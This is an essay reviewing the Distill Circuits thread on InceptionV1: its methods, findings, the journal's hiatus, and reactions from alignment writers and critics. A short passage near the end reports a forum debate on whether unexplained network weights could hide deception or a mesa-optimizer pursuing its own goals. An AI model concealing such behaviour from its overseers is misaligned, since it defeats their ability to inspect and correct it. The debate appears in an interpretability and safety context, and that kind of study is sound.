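# The Distill Circuits thread (2020–21) and its reception

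## What the series set out to do, what it published and how it stopped

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles about the inside of one image-recognition network. The online journal Distill published it between March 2020 and April 2021, and a small group of researchers at the AI company OpenAI, led by Chris Olah, wrote most of it. They set out to see what would happen if they went through a network neuron by neuron and tried to work out what each one does and how it connects to the others. They used the word "circuit" for a small set of connected neurons that together carry out some computation. The term is now standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behavior. The project stopped early, before it had published descriptions of most of the network.

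Most interpretability research at the time aimed at simple explanations of a whole network's behavior. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay, proposed treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of study. A few months later, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Olah (2020) compared a network to a computer program that has lost its variable names. To read such a program, you first find out what each variable stands for, then read the code that connects them. Olah ended by challenging the field to understand one network completely. He said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network in that sense, and that it was not clear how to define success.

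### How the network computes

The group chose InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures that includes over a hundred breeds of dog. It has about 10,000 neurons, arranged in three plain layers followed by nine blocks. Each block splits into four parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin at the end (Voss et al., 2021, *Branch Specialization*). The model was old by 2020, but *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had already used it, and Olah said in his talk that the group stayed with it because of the effort already invested.

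In a network of this kind a neuron is one channel, a single pattern-matching function that the network applies at every position in the image. To get its value at one position, the network takes a small window of the layer below, often 3×3 or 5×5 positions. It multiplies the value of every lower neuron at every place in the window by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. A final step called ReLU replaces any negative result with zero:

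activation at (x, y) = max(0, b + Σ wᵢ(dx, dy) · aᵢ(x + dx, y + dy))

Here aᵢ is the activity of lower neuron i, dx and dy give a position within the window, and b is the constant. Activity in the lower neuron at that position raises the upper neuron's activity if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

The weights between any two neurons therefore form a little grid of numbers, which a researcher can draw as a picture. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, build most of their diagrams this way. The quantities add up fast. A neuron with a 5×5 window onto the 256 neurons of the layer mixed3a has 6,400 such numbers. (InceptionV1 complicates this a little: it first squeezes the 256 channels into a smaller set, and the authors multiply the two stages of weights together, which ignores a ReLU in between.)

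The sliding window reuses the same weights at every position, so the network needs one neuron per pattern instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, count this among their biggest advantages over neuroscientists who study vision in brains.

A grid of weights can't be interpreted until you know what the neurons at both ends respond to. The series relies mainly on two tools to find this out, feature visualizations and dataset examples. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) defines both in passing. A feature visualization is an artificial image, made by starting from random noise and having an optimizer change the pixels step by step to make one chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. Whatever differs from noise at the end is there because it raised the neuron's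 activity. Dataset examples are the real pictures in a dataset that make the neuron fire most.

Dataset examples and feature visualizations each make up for a weakness in the other. In his talk, Olah discussed a neuron whose top dataset examples are all dogs and asked whether it detected heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The photographs were not enough to tell, because a dog's head has all of these. The feature visualization showed snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head. But an optimized image shows only the extreme of a neuron's behavior, and real pictures help check what activates it in practice.

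### A publishing experiment

Distill was a volunteer-run journal for interactive articles on machine learning. A paper about ten neurons is unusual in that field, and the journal created a new format, the thread, for work on this scale. A thread was to consist of short articles on early-stage research, interspersed with critical commentary by experts in adjacent fields, and an open Slack channel where anyone could follow or join the work. Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to admit, and an uninvolved editor would settle disagreements. Distill said the format might be great or terrible, and planned to run two threads before reconsidering it. The other thread was about self-organizing systems, and Distill's index of articles lists no third.

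The Slack channel grew from more than 300 members when the article on curve detectors appeared in 2020 to more than 600 by the end of January 2021, according to Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) in *Curve Circuits*. Far fewer people were active. When the channel had about 300 members, Olah said in a talk that about 20 participated actively, with about ten researchers from several institutions running circuits projects. Their influence on the published thread is visible mostly in the acknowledgments, where the authors thank channel members for comments on drafts. Two contributors from outside the core group, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, wrote a code notebook for *Visualizing Weights* and share credit for that article.

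Most of the articles deal with a few neurons at a time. Toward the end the authors turned to patterns that run through whole layers, partly because the small scale of circuits had been one of the approach's major limitations, as Petrov, Voss and colleagues conceded in *Weight Banding* (2021).

| Date | Article | Lead author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2020 | *Zoom In* | Olah | Essay making the case for studying neurons and weights |
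| April 2020 | *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* | Olah | Sorts the neurons of the first five layers into families |
| Mid-2020 | *Curve Detectors* | Cammarata | Tests whether ten neurons in mixed3b really respond to curves |
| December 8, 2020 | *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* | Olah | Rotated, rescaled and recolored copies of the same feature |
| January 27, 2021 | *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | Schubert | Fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse on the other |
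| January 30, 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | Cammarata | How the weights build curve detectors, with a hand-made copy |
| February 4, 2021 | *Visualizing Weights* | Voss | Methods for drawing and reading weights |
| April 5, 2021 | *Branch Specialization* | Voss | Related neurons gather in the same branch |
| April 8, 2021 | *Weight Banding* | Petrov | Horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer |

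The publication dates are a poor guide to when the research was done. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and gave a keynote on the ideas in 2019. *Visualizing Weights* grew out of one of Olah's internal documents, and *Branch Specialization* out of an earlier draft. So the six articles published in the four months to April 2021 were partly write-ups of what the group already knew.

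### Coverage and missing articles

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" covered 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network. It described its families of neurons as ad hoc and expressed little confidence in some of them. It also reported that the attention given to each neuron varied enormously. A few were to get whole articles, while many had received only minutes of cursory study. In mixed3b, the last of the five layers it covered, a good number of neurons fitted no neat category.

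Only two families, the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, had their own articles. The group expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, during which Nick Cammarata labeled over 800 images by hand to check a single neuron.

The group knew more than it published. Olah claimed in a talk that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in early vision. Eighty percent of the 1,056 early vision neurons is under 850, so more than 2,000 of the understood neurons would be in deeper layers. The group never published a catalog of these in the thread. In April 2021 Voss and colleagues still had no full taxonomy of mixed4a, the next layer after those in the published overview. An outsider therefore cannot check the figure of 3,000 or find out what "quite well" meant for a typical neuron.

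The thread published a good part of what *Zoom In* announced, including separate articles on curve detectors and their wiring, on equivariance, and on how high-low frequency detectors help to find the boundaries of objects. Other promised articles never came out. The group had split one long paper on curves into three, covering the neurons' behavior, their circuits and a comparison across models, but did not publish the comparison, which seems to me the most serious gap.

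of them all, because the opening essay's claim that similar features form in different networks rested, by its authors' own account, on anecdotal evidence. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does include a shorter comparison of this kind, for its own family.

The study of dog heads also never appeared. *Zoom In* sketched a circuit across four layers that handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then merges them, and Olah and colleagues promised a full analysis in which they would test their account by editing the weights. They had argued in the same essay that such edits make claims about circuits falsifiable, so the analysis would have demonstrated the method on a high-level feature. The only result made public was a line in Olah's slides, where he reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

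Some smaller promises were not kept either. Voss and colleagues left their better techniques for tracing influence across several layers for "a future article". *Zoom In* mentioned expected contributions from Stefan Sietzen, an active member of the Slack channel, who appears in later acknowledgments but never as an author. Olah mentioned several unpublished drafts in 2020, but none visibly became an article by an outside group.

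Regular expert criticism was half the purpose of the format, but it hardly happened in public. *Branch Specialization* carries a comment by two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, and appears to be the only article in the series with one. Some criticism took place in private, and readers of the thread saw only its results. Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in their methods, and credit Brian Wandell in particular with challenging them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the image changes. The later articles on curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both use them.

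### The end of the thread

On July 2, 2021, twelve weeks after *Weight Banding*, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that could be extended indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the notice. They explained that the volunteer editors were burnt out after sometimes spending more than 50 hours improving a single submission. The editors also had to mentor authors and then accept or reject their work. Articles by editors attracted accusations of self-promotion, although the editors thought these articles were among the best things about the journal. They had also stopped believing the journal's founding theory, that publication in a journal would make institutions take unconventional work seriously, and now recommended that most authors publish on their own websites. The journal never resumed. Its front page, Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be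 Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives its years of operation as 2016 to 2021.

The notice explicitly allowed existing threads to keep adding articles, so the journal's closure did not force the Circuits thread to end. The editors had meant to reassess the thread format after two trials, but they gave no verdict on it in the notice. The documented reasons explain why Distill closed, but we can only infer why the Circuits authors did not use the exemption.

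The series most likely stopped because the people working on it moved on to other work. Olah left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that started in 2021. That December, his new group opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on its own website that applies the same approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The new series kept the name and much of the style, and it was self-published, as the hiatus notice had recommended. Exhaustion may also have contributed, as may the amount of work the method required, given that ten neurons had taken months, but these are only guesses.

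Nobody finished reverse-engineering InceptionV1 in the meantime. Gorton (2024) described applying newer tools to its early layers as a return to "the original project", and Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* still called branch specialization in the later layers an enigma.

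## The authors' case that neurons and weights can be read

Because the group described only a small part of InceptionV1, its case rests on three general claims and a handful of worked examples. Olah and colleagues set out the claims in *Zoom In*:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer (a single neuron is the simplest case), and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
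2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues deliberately claimed more than they could prove. Their example was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

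If features or circuits could not be understood, the project would fail. It could continue without universality, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

Researchers already disagreed about features. Some thought it almost trivial that networks contain meaningful neurons, while others believed that networks respond mainly to texture and that people had misread the apparent counterexamples. The two views are hard to tell apart from a few pictures, since a neuron that detects fur will also fire for most photographs of dogs.

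Olah and colleagues proposed to settle such disputes by studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, making claims that an experiment could refute. They compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, in which researchers don't agree on what to study or how to judge the results. Some people wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted user studies. Both mostly test whether a method is useful, but Olah and colleagues cared more about whether its findings were true.

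Reliably true statements about a whole network are very hard to make, but they are much easier to make about a circuit of a few neurons. If you understand the circuit, you should be able to predict what will happen when you edit its weights. If the circuit is small enough, you can even work this out mathematically. But you will have learned only about a dozen neurons, not about how the network behaves. The authors hoped researchers could eventually break down claims about behavior into claims about circuits, but the series offers little evidence for this.

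### Ten curve detectors

The group chose curve detectors as its main example because they fall between the edge detectors in a vision network's first layer, which hardly anyone disputes, and detectors for ears or cars, which are more controversial. Curves are also easy to draw with a program, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels. The ten curve detectors, all in mixed3b, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle.

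Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence, which they also recommended as a toolkit for studying other neurons:

1. Feature visualization: images optimized to excite the neurons consistently show curves.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flawed or slightly rotated curves.
3. Synthetic examples: the neurons respond as expected to drawn curves, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
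4. Joint tuning: as the authors rotate a photograph that excites one detector, its response fades and the next detector starts to fire.
5. Implementation: the authors can read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons.
6. Use: neurons in the next layer that rely on curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: weights that the authors wrote themselves produce neurons that behave much like the originals.

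It is fairly easy to show that a neuron fires for curves, but harder to show that it does nothing else. A second function might appear only in weak responses, which you would miss if you looked only at the images that activate the neuron most. The group therefore studied one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, over its whole range of activity.

This neuron fires in only 11% of cases. Cammarata took a fixed number of images from each band of activation and, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, sorted more than 800 of them by hand into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and proper curves produced the highest activations.

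The results are less tidy for weak responses. Strong responses are so rare that most of the images in the dataset that would count as curves seem to make the neuron fire weakly or not at all. The authors blamed this partly on labeling errors, which matter a lot when true curves are rare. For the same reason they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to show a detector's false alarms and misses. Instead they multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs:

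contribution of level a = a × P(a)

The sum over all levels is the neuron's expected activation. Curves and imperfect curves together make up 55% of it.

By itself, 55% is not very impressive. "Curve Detectors" attributes the rest to labeling errors and noisy images, and gives some evidence. To see what had made 3b:379 fire, Cammarata and his coauthors multiplied the activity of each neuron in the layer below by its weight and made a picture from the result. These pictures often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed when labeling the images. After hundreds of curves, he had started to see afterimages. But he did all the labeling himself, and the pictures used to correct his labels came from the network under study.

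The drawn curves are better evidence, because the authors could change one property at a time. The strongest activation from a drawing was 24 standard deviations above the average on the dataset. Color, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Angles activated the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the authors rounded off the corner.

The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations, and the authors concluded that curve detectors are fragile. They saw the same fragility in neurons as early as the second layer. The ten detectors leave two large gaps in the range of angles. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps, and Gorton later found more curve detectors there using sparse autoencoders. Curve detectors also respond to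 short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the authors offered several explanations for this without favoring one.

Another concern was time, since the study took months and the group had planned a week. The authors replied that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that a feature visualization and some dataset examples are usually enough for that. This makes it more plausible that people could examine 10,000 neurons. But the long study was meant to convince skeptics who didn't trust a first glance, and most neurons would never be studied at that length.

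The authors used 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer, as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Its responses to drawn curves suggest that it detects upward-facing curves, with some confusing extra behavior at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it really detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

The curve detectors in mixed3b get their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a 5×5 grid. If both respond most strongly to the same angle, the grid contains an arc of strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or close to zero. The early detector therefore excites the later one wherever it detects a small piece of curve tangent to the larger one. If they respond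 most strongly to opposite angles, the weights along the arc are negative.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the arc covers five squares of the grid, and that each square has a weight of +1 from the early detector for the same angle and −1 from the detector for the opposite angle. A curve that follows the arc makes the same-angle detector fire in all five squares and adds 5 to the total. A piece of the curve that covers only one square adds 1. A curve that bends the opposite way activates the other detector and lowers the total.

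Early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but the ones in mixed3b don't. The negative weights probably serve to prevent this unwanted response, since inhibition from the opposite detector would cancel it.

Weights between more complex features can make sense in the same way. One neuron in the dog-head circuit responds to a head attached to a neck, and the detector for right-facing heads excites it only on the side where the head should be. Where the network merges left-facing and right-facing heads, the two sets of weights extend from the center in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place for both. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this arrangement, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

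*Curve Circuits* tests its account of curve detection by building an artificial version of the circuit. In the 2020 talk Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. It was a "clean room" design, written from an understanding of the algorithm without copying the trained weights. Edge detectors feed into rudimentary lines, these feed into lines and early curves, and those feed into the final curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* compares the artificial neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond similarly across a range of radii and angles. The artificial neurons cope less well with changes in color and texture.

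In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called being able to write weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". This seems right, and the hand-written weights are the most convincing result in the series. They show that the algorithm the authors described detects curves, but they can't show that the original neurons do nothing else, because the authors left out many small weights whose role they didn't understand.

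Those small weights are a general problem. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues explained that they normally look at the largest weights because each neuron has too many small ones to examine in practice. They didn't know how much of a neuron's behavior the small weights explain. They also gave an example where multiplying weights across layers is misleading. Some boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction, so fine texture at a given spot can excite or inhibit them, depending on what is next to it. The two effects cancel out in the multiplied weights, making texture seem to have no influence.

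### Other features and larger patterns

The authors use high-low frequency detectors to answer a possible objection, that people only understand features they already expected to find. Nobody on the team had predicted these fifteen neurons in mixed3a, which fire, for instance, where the fine detail of a hummingbird's head feathers meets an out-of-focus background.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns, to the weights leading into these neurons. This yields two factors, each a weighted group of earlier neurons. One group responds to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of angle. Each detector is excited by one group on one side and by the other group on the opposite side, and the orientation of this arrangement varies between detectors. InceptionV1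 has a bottleneck at this point that reduces the number of channels, which may make the two factors look cleaner than they otherwise would, but the paper reports similar factors in networks without one.

High-low frequency detectors seem mainly useful for finding the edges of objects. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries.

Both families consist of rotated copies of one feature, a pattern the authors called equivariance. Olah and colleagues borrowed the definition from group theory:

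f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For curve detectors, x is the image around some position, g is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees, and f(x) is the list of ten activations. Rotating the image and then reading the activations gives the same result as reading them first and then shifting each one to the neuron for the new angle. This is only approximately true, since some families are missing a copy and some copies have slightly different wiring. The symmetry still saves a great deal of work, because someone who understands one detector mostly understands the other nine. The authors also found copies that differ in size or color, and mirrored pairs in the middle layers.

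"Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks" used equivariance to predict which features a new network would learn. The authors trained a network in which half the neurons came in sixteen rotated copies by design, and found versions of the same curve, boundary and fur detectors in it. They counted this as a success for interpretability. The prediction was a real one, but they judged the resemblance by eye, and the new network, which they had not tuned, was terrible at classifying images.

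*Branch Specialization* reports that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch that holds 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If each neuron had an independent 96/480 = 0.2 chance of being in that branch, the probability of this would be 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black and white from color are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The same calculation gives (1/8)⁹, or less than 1 in 100 million.

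These numbers rule out random placement but don't identify the cause. The branch with the curve neurons also has larger windows than its neighbors, 5×5 instead of 3×3 or 1×1, and curves may need more room. "Branch Specialization" raises this objection and answers that the 5×5 branch in mixed3a contains no curve neurons and the 5×5 branch in mixed3b contains no color neurons, even though the two layers have fairly similar features. The answer is reasonable, but it is based on a single pair of layers.

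*Weight Banding* has the clearest experiments on causes. When Petrov and colleagues trained a network on images rotated by 90 degrees, the horizontal stripes in the weights of its last convolutional layer became vertical. When they removed the averaging over all positions at the end of the network, the stripes disappeared in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. They suspected that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy. They offered no practical advice based on these results.

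### Evidence across networks

*Zoom In* offers only anecdotal evidence for universality. The authors had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several well-known networks and in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had shown that different networks contain highly correlated neurons, but a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also be correlated, despite detecting different features. A proper test would first establish what several features are, then find them in many models, and finally check that the same weights connect them.

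"High-Low Frequency Detectors" reports these detectors in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, and shows that the same two factors produce them in several networks. This is good evidence for one family of neurons in early vision, but it doesn't justify Olah's wording a few months later, when he told 80,000 Hours that a differently built network is "literally learning the same weights".

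### Neurons with several meanings

"Zoom In" also acknowledges the most serious obstacle to reading a network neuron by neuron. Some neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produces separate images of whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle property they share.

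Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the same weights link 25 pairs of meanings, so you can't study any pair separately. A strong positive weight may exist because wheels are evidence for cars, but it also connects everything else the first neuron responds to with everything else the second one does.

The way the network handles cars offers a clue to why such neurons exist. The layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of having its own car detector. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing can't just be a failure to tell them apart.

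Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Features along such directions interfere with each other only slightly, and hardly at all if they rarely occur together.

Suppose one neuron fires for poodles and cars, and another fires for terriers and cars. A later layer can recognize a car when both neurons are active, so two neurons carry three features. But a poodle next to a terrier would also activate both neurons and look like a car, so the scheme works well only if such combinations are rare.

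The authors hoped to "unfold" a network into a larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning, or to train networks that don't mix meanings in the first place, but they had no method for either. In the 2020 talk, Olah asked whether there might be features that researchers never see because each is only a small part of many neurons. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he was still worried about this, and said that until researchers understand superposition, a network could always suddenly behave in ways they had not foreseen.

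## How alignment writers and interpretability researchers judged it

*Zoom In*, the first essay, got its warmest reception from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. When it came out in March 2020, they praised it on their forums mainly for making claims specific and testable enough for others to build on. If networks do contain meaningful features and circuits, finding a new circuit is a legitimate scientific result, and a more important one if the same circuit appears in many networks.

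This praise was for a research program, since the group had not yet published most of its evidence. About a year later, an alignment researcher read most of the series and was more impressed. The researcher usually found the first three kinds of evidence for a claim convincing enough, and the articles would then give three more. The handwritten curve circuit seemed to the researcher a good validation of the whole approach. But the researcher also called universality the most speculative of the three claims, and noted that the circuit has 50,000 parameters, far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

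Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, the neuroscientists whose comment Distill printed with *Branch Specialization*, were excited for a different reason. The brain also divides visual processing into streams, one that identifies objects and another that represents where they are, although the neurons in the two look similar up close. Neuroscientists still don't know how these streams form, and many would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions. The artificial networks specialized without such instructions, and apparently even without built-in branches. Nolan and Hawes took this to mean that the mechanisms that first separate the pathways may matter most.

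Nolan and Hawes also saw clear differences between brains and artificial networks. Brains fine-tune how individual neurons respond, both between circuits and within them, and Nolan and Hawes wondered whether artificial networks would benefit from the same. They suggested disabling the units that correspond to neurons lost in early Alzheimer's disease, to see what the network can no longer do. Their comment is friendly and takes the article's findings as given, and Nolan had already commented on a draft. It is evidence that the work interested neuroscientists, but not that the group had interpreted its neurons correctly.

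### Early objections

Some forum readers were less sure. One brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to simple rules. You can predict what a single square will do next, but you generally have to run the game to find out what the grid will look like after a million steps. Understanding each small part of a network may likewise tell you little about the whole.

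Other readers replied that networks learn from the real world, which is full of repeated structure such as trees and cars, so a trained network should reflect some of that structure. A cryptographic scrambling function like SHA-256 has no such structure to reflect. Even the Game of Life has many stable patterns, and the Hashlife algorithm exploits the repetition to skip ahead in the simulation. These are good reasons to expect some order at larger scales, but they don't show that a catalog of small circuits will reveal it. Olah and colleagues only hoped that it would.

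A reader who admitted to not having read the article yet raised another objection, citing the success of very deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total instead of replacing it. To this reader, these networks looked more like a continuous massaging of the data than a series of steps a person could follow.

The series partly answers this objection. *Branch Specialization* points out that the blocks of a residual network can also be seen as parallel branches, because their corrections are added together. Voss and colleagues typically saw such blocks specialize in very deep networks, such as ResNet-152. However, they expected the running total to be unusually polysemantic, so the objector had a point about that part of the network.

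### Doubts about method

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos of Facebook AI Research, was the most detailed criticism of this style of work. It covers interpretability in general but repeatedly cites Olah's group as an example of research that builds on visualizations and single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos worried mainly that a striking picture makes people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is accurate.

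This had already happened with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Other researchers had randomized a network's parameters and found that many of these methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps looked right because they emphasized edges, which people notice anyway.

Leavitt and Morcos thought that pictures of neurons encourage people to assume that the picture represents how the neuron behaves, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that its behavior is representative of the network. They borrowed an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how the first assumption can fail. A neuron might respond most strongly to random static, yet optimizing an image to activate it could produce a plain gray square.

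They challenged the second assumption with their own experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response varies between categories of image. They trained networks with a penalty for class selectivity and found that the networks mostly performed well without that selectivity, and sometimes better. They concluded that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring.

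I don't think this result damages the series much.

A curve detector responds to curves on cups, wheels and snakes, so it may not be very class-selective. A network could do without class selectivity and still depend on curve detectors.

Their advice on hypotheses is harder to answer. Leavitt and Morcos ranked four versions of one claim from very weak to strong:

- Very weak: feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. This is too vague to refute.
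- Weak: if selectivity matters, such neurons should exist. Finding them doesn't tell you whether the network needs them.
- Average: removing such neurons should lower the network's accuracy.
- Strong: removing neurons selective for, say, curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread over many neurons should do more damage than removing single ones.

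Both sides agreed that claims should be falsifiable, which Olah and colleagues had also made their standard. The later articles do some of what Leavitt and Morcos wanted by sorting images blind and taking measurements on drawn curves, but much of this evidence is about what makes a neuron fire. Olah's unpublished result on right-facing animals is closer to the strong version, because it concerns what the network gets wrong when a detector is missing. However, the result is only a line on a slide, so it can't settle much.

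Later work has fared somewhat better by this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that hypotheses in causal and mechanistic research are more often falsifiable, though only weakly to moderately so. It also argues that debugging a model this way requires a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. The paper is assessing the later field, but the series also had difficulty meeting these requirements whenever a neuron had several meanings.

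Leavitt and Morcos also warned that people who inspect pictures may cherry-pick, even unintentionally. Olah's group had a good reply to the suspicion that it was hiding awkward neurons, because it published the weights for every neuron. Ludwig Schubert also built Microscope, a tool that let skeptics look up any neuron, not just the ones in the articles. The published examples may still not be typical, though. The two families with their own articles contain 25 of about 10,000 neurons, and the group chose curve detectors partly because they were convenient to study.

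Cammarata, one of the thread's authors, has since given its critics a better example than they had. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he now believes that the group misread the circuit of car and dog neurons that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. He says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. It was the only such circuit the group showed and the only one he ever saw. The weights were public the whole time, which suggests that publishing them does little to stop a persuasive example from misleading people.

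### A new field beside an old one

The series also affected who studied neural networks and what they called their work. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who coined it to distinguish circuits from saliency maps. They consider the approach crucial and novel in computer vision.

The Circuits approach was much less novel in language research. When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had been analyzing the internals of these models since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. They already studied single neurons, and argued over whether a correlation between a neuron and a concept showed that the network used the concept. Many newcomers didn't know this literature. They often came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that understanding AI could reduce an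 existential risk, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Established researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

The label "mechanistic" came to depend on who had written a paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide classed this technique as mechanistic but the paper it credited for the technique as non-mechanistic.

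Most of these complaints are about the followers, not the Distill articles. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, and they see signs that the two groups are growing closer. Some of the older criticism does apply to the series, including the argument that you can't reduce a large model to the sum of its neurons.

### Labor and safety

Even a correct reading of InceptionV1 might not be worth the effort. The ten curve detectors took months of work, and the networks that alignment researchers worry about are far larger. The thread's best answer to this problem was equivariance. The reader who reviewed the series in 2021 estimated that equivariance cuts the amount you need to understand in the curve circuits by a factor of about 50, but wondered whether language has anything similar, since sentences can't be rotated the way images can.

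The 2020 forum discussion had already turned to whether this work would make AI safer. Even if researchers became very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights, the other 5% might still hide something dangerous, such as deception or a mesa-optimizer (a learned process inside the network that pursues its own goals).

People answered this in several ways:

- One could rebuild the understood 95% as a separate, transparent program and see how much performance it loses. A large loss would show that the 5% mattered, and would count against the circuits approach as science.
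- Once researchers know what makes circuits form, they might train networks to be more readable and raise the 95% to 99.9%.
- Something as large as deception probably wouldn't end up hidden by accident. It would take a network that was already hiding it, so researchers could use their partial understanding during training to keep deception from developing in the first place.

If the last answer's assumption held, partial understanding would be enough. A critic replied that important computations might be hard to unravel even if nothing was trying to hide them. Nobody in the discussion had evidence either way.

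Defenders of *Zoom In* also said that it was meant to address a scientific question, not to solve these problems directly. In their view, its value for safety depends on whether you think understanding is a prerequisite for applications. This describes the essay fairly, but it leaves open how much understanding the applications need.

Two sides argued about that question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from 2023 about the later work on language models. The skeptics wanted to measure how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. You first replace a component of the model with its average output, which makes the model's predictions worse. Then you replace it with code that does what your explanation says, and see how much of the loss you recover:

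share explained = (L_average − L_explanation) / (L_average − L_original)

L is the model's prediction error. In a hypothetical case where the error is normally 3.0, rises to 4.0 with the average and falls to 3.5 with the explanation, the explanation accounts for half the gap between 3.0 and 4.0.

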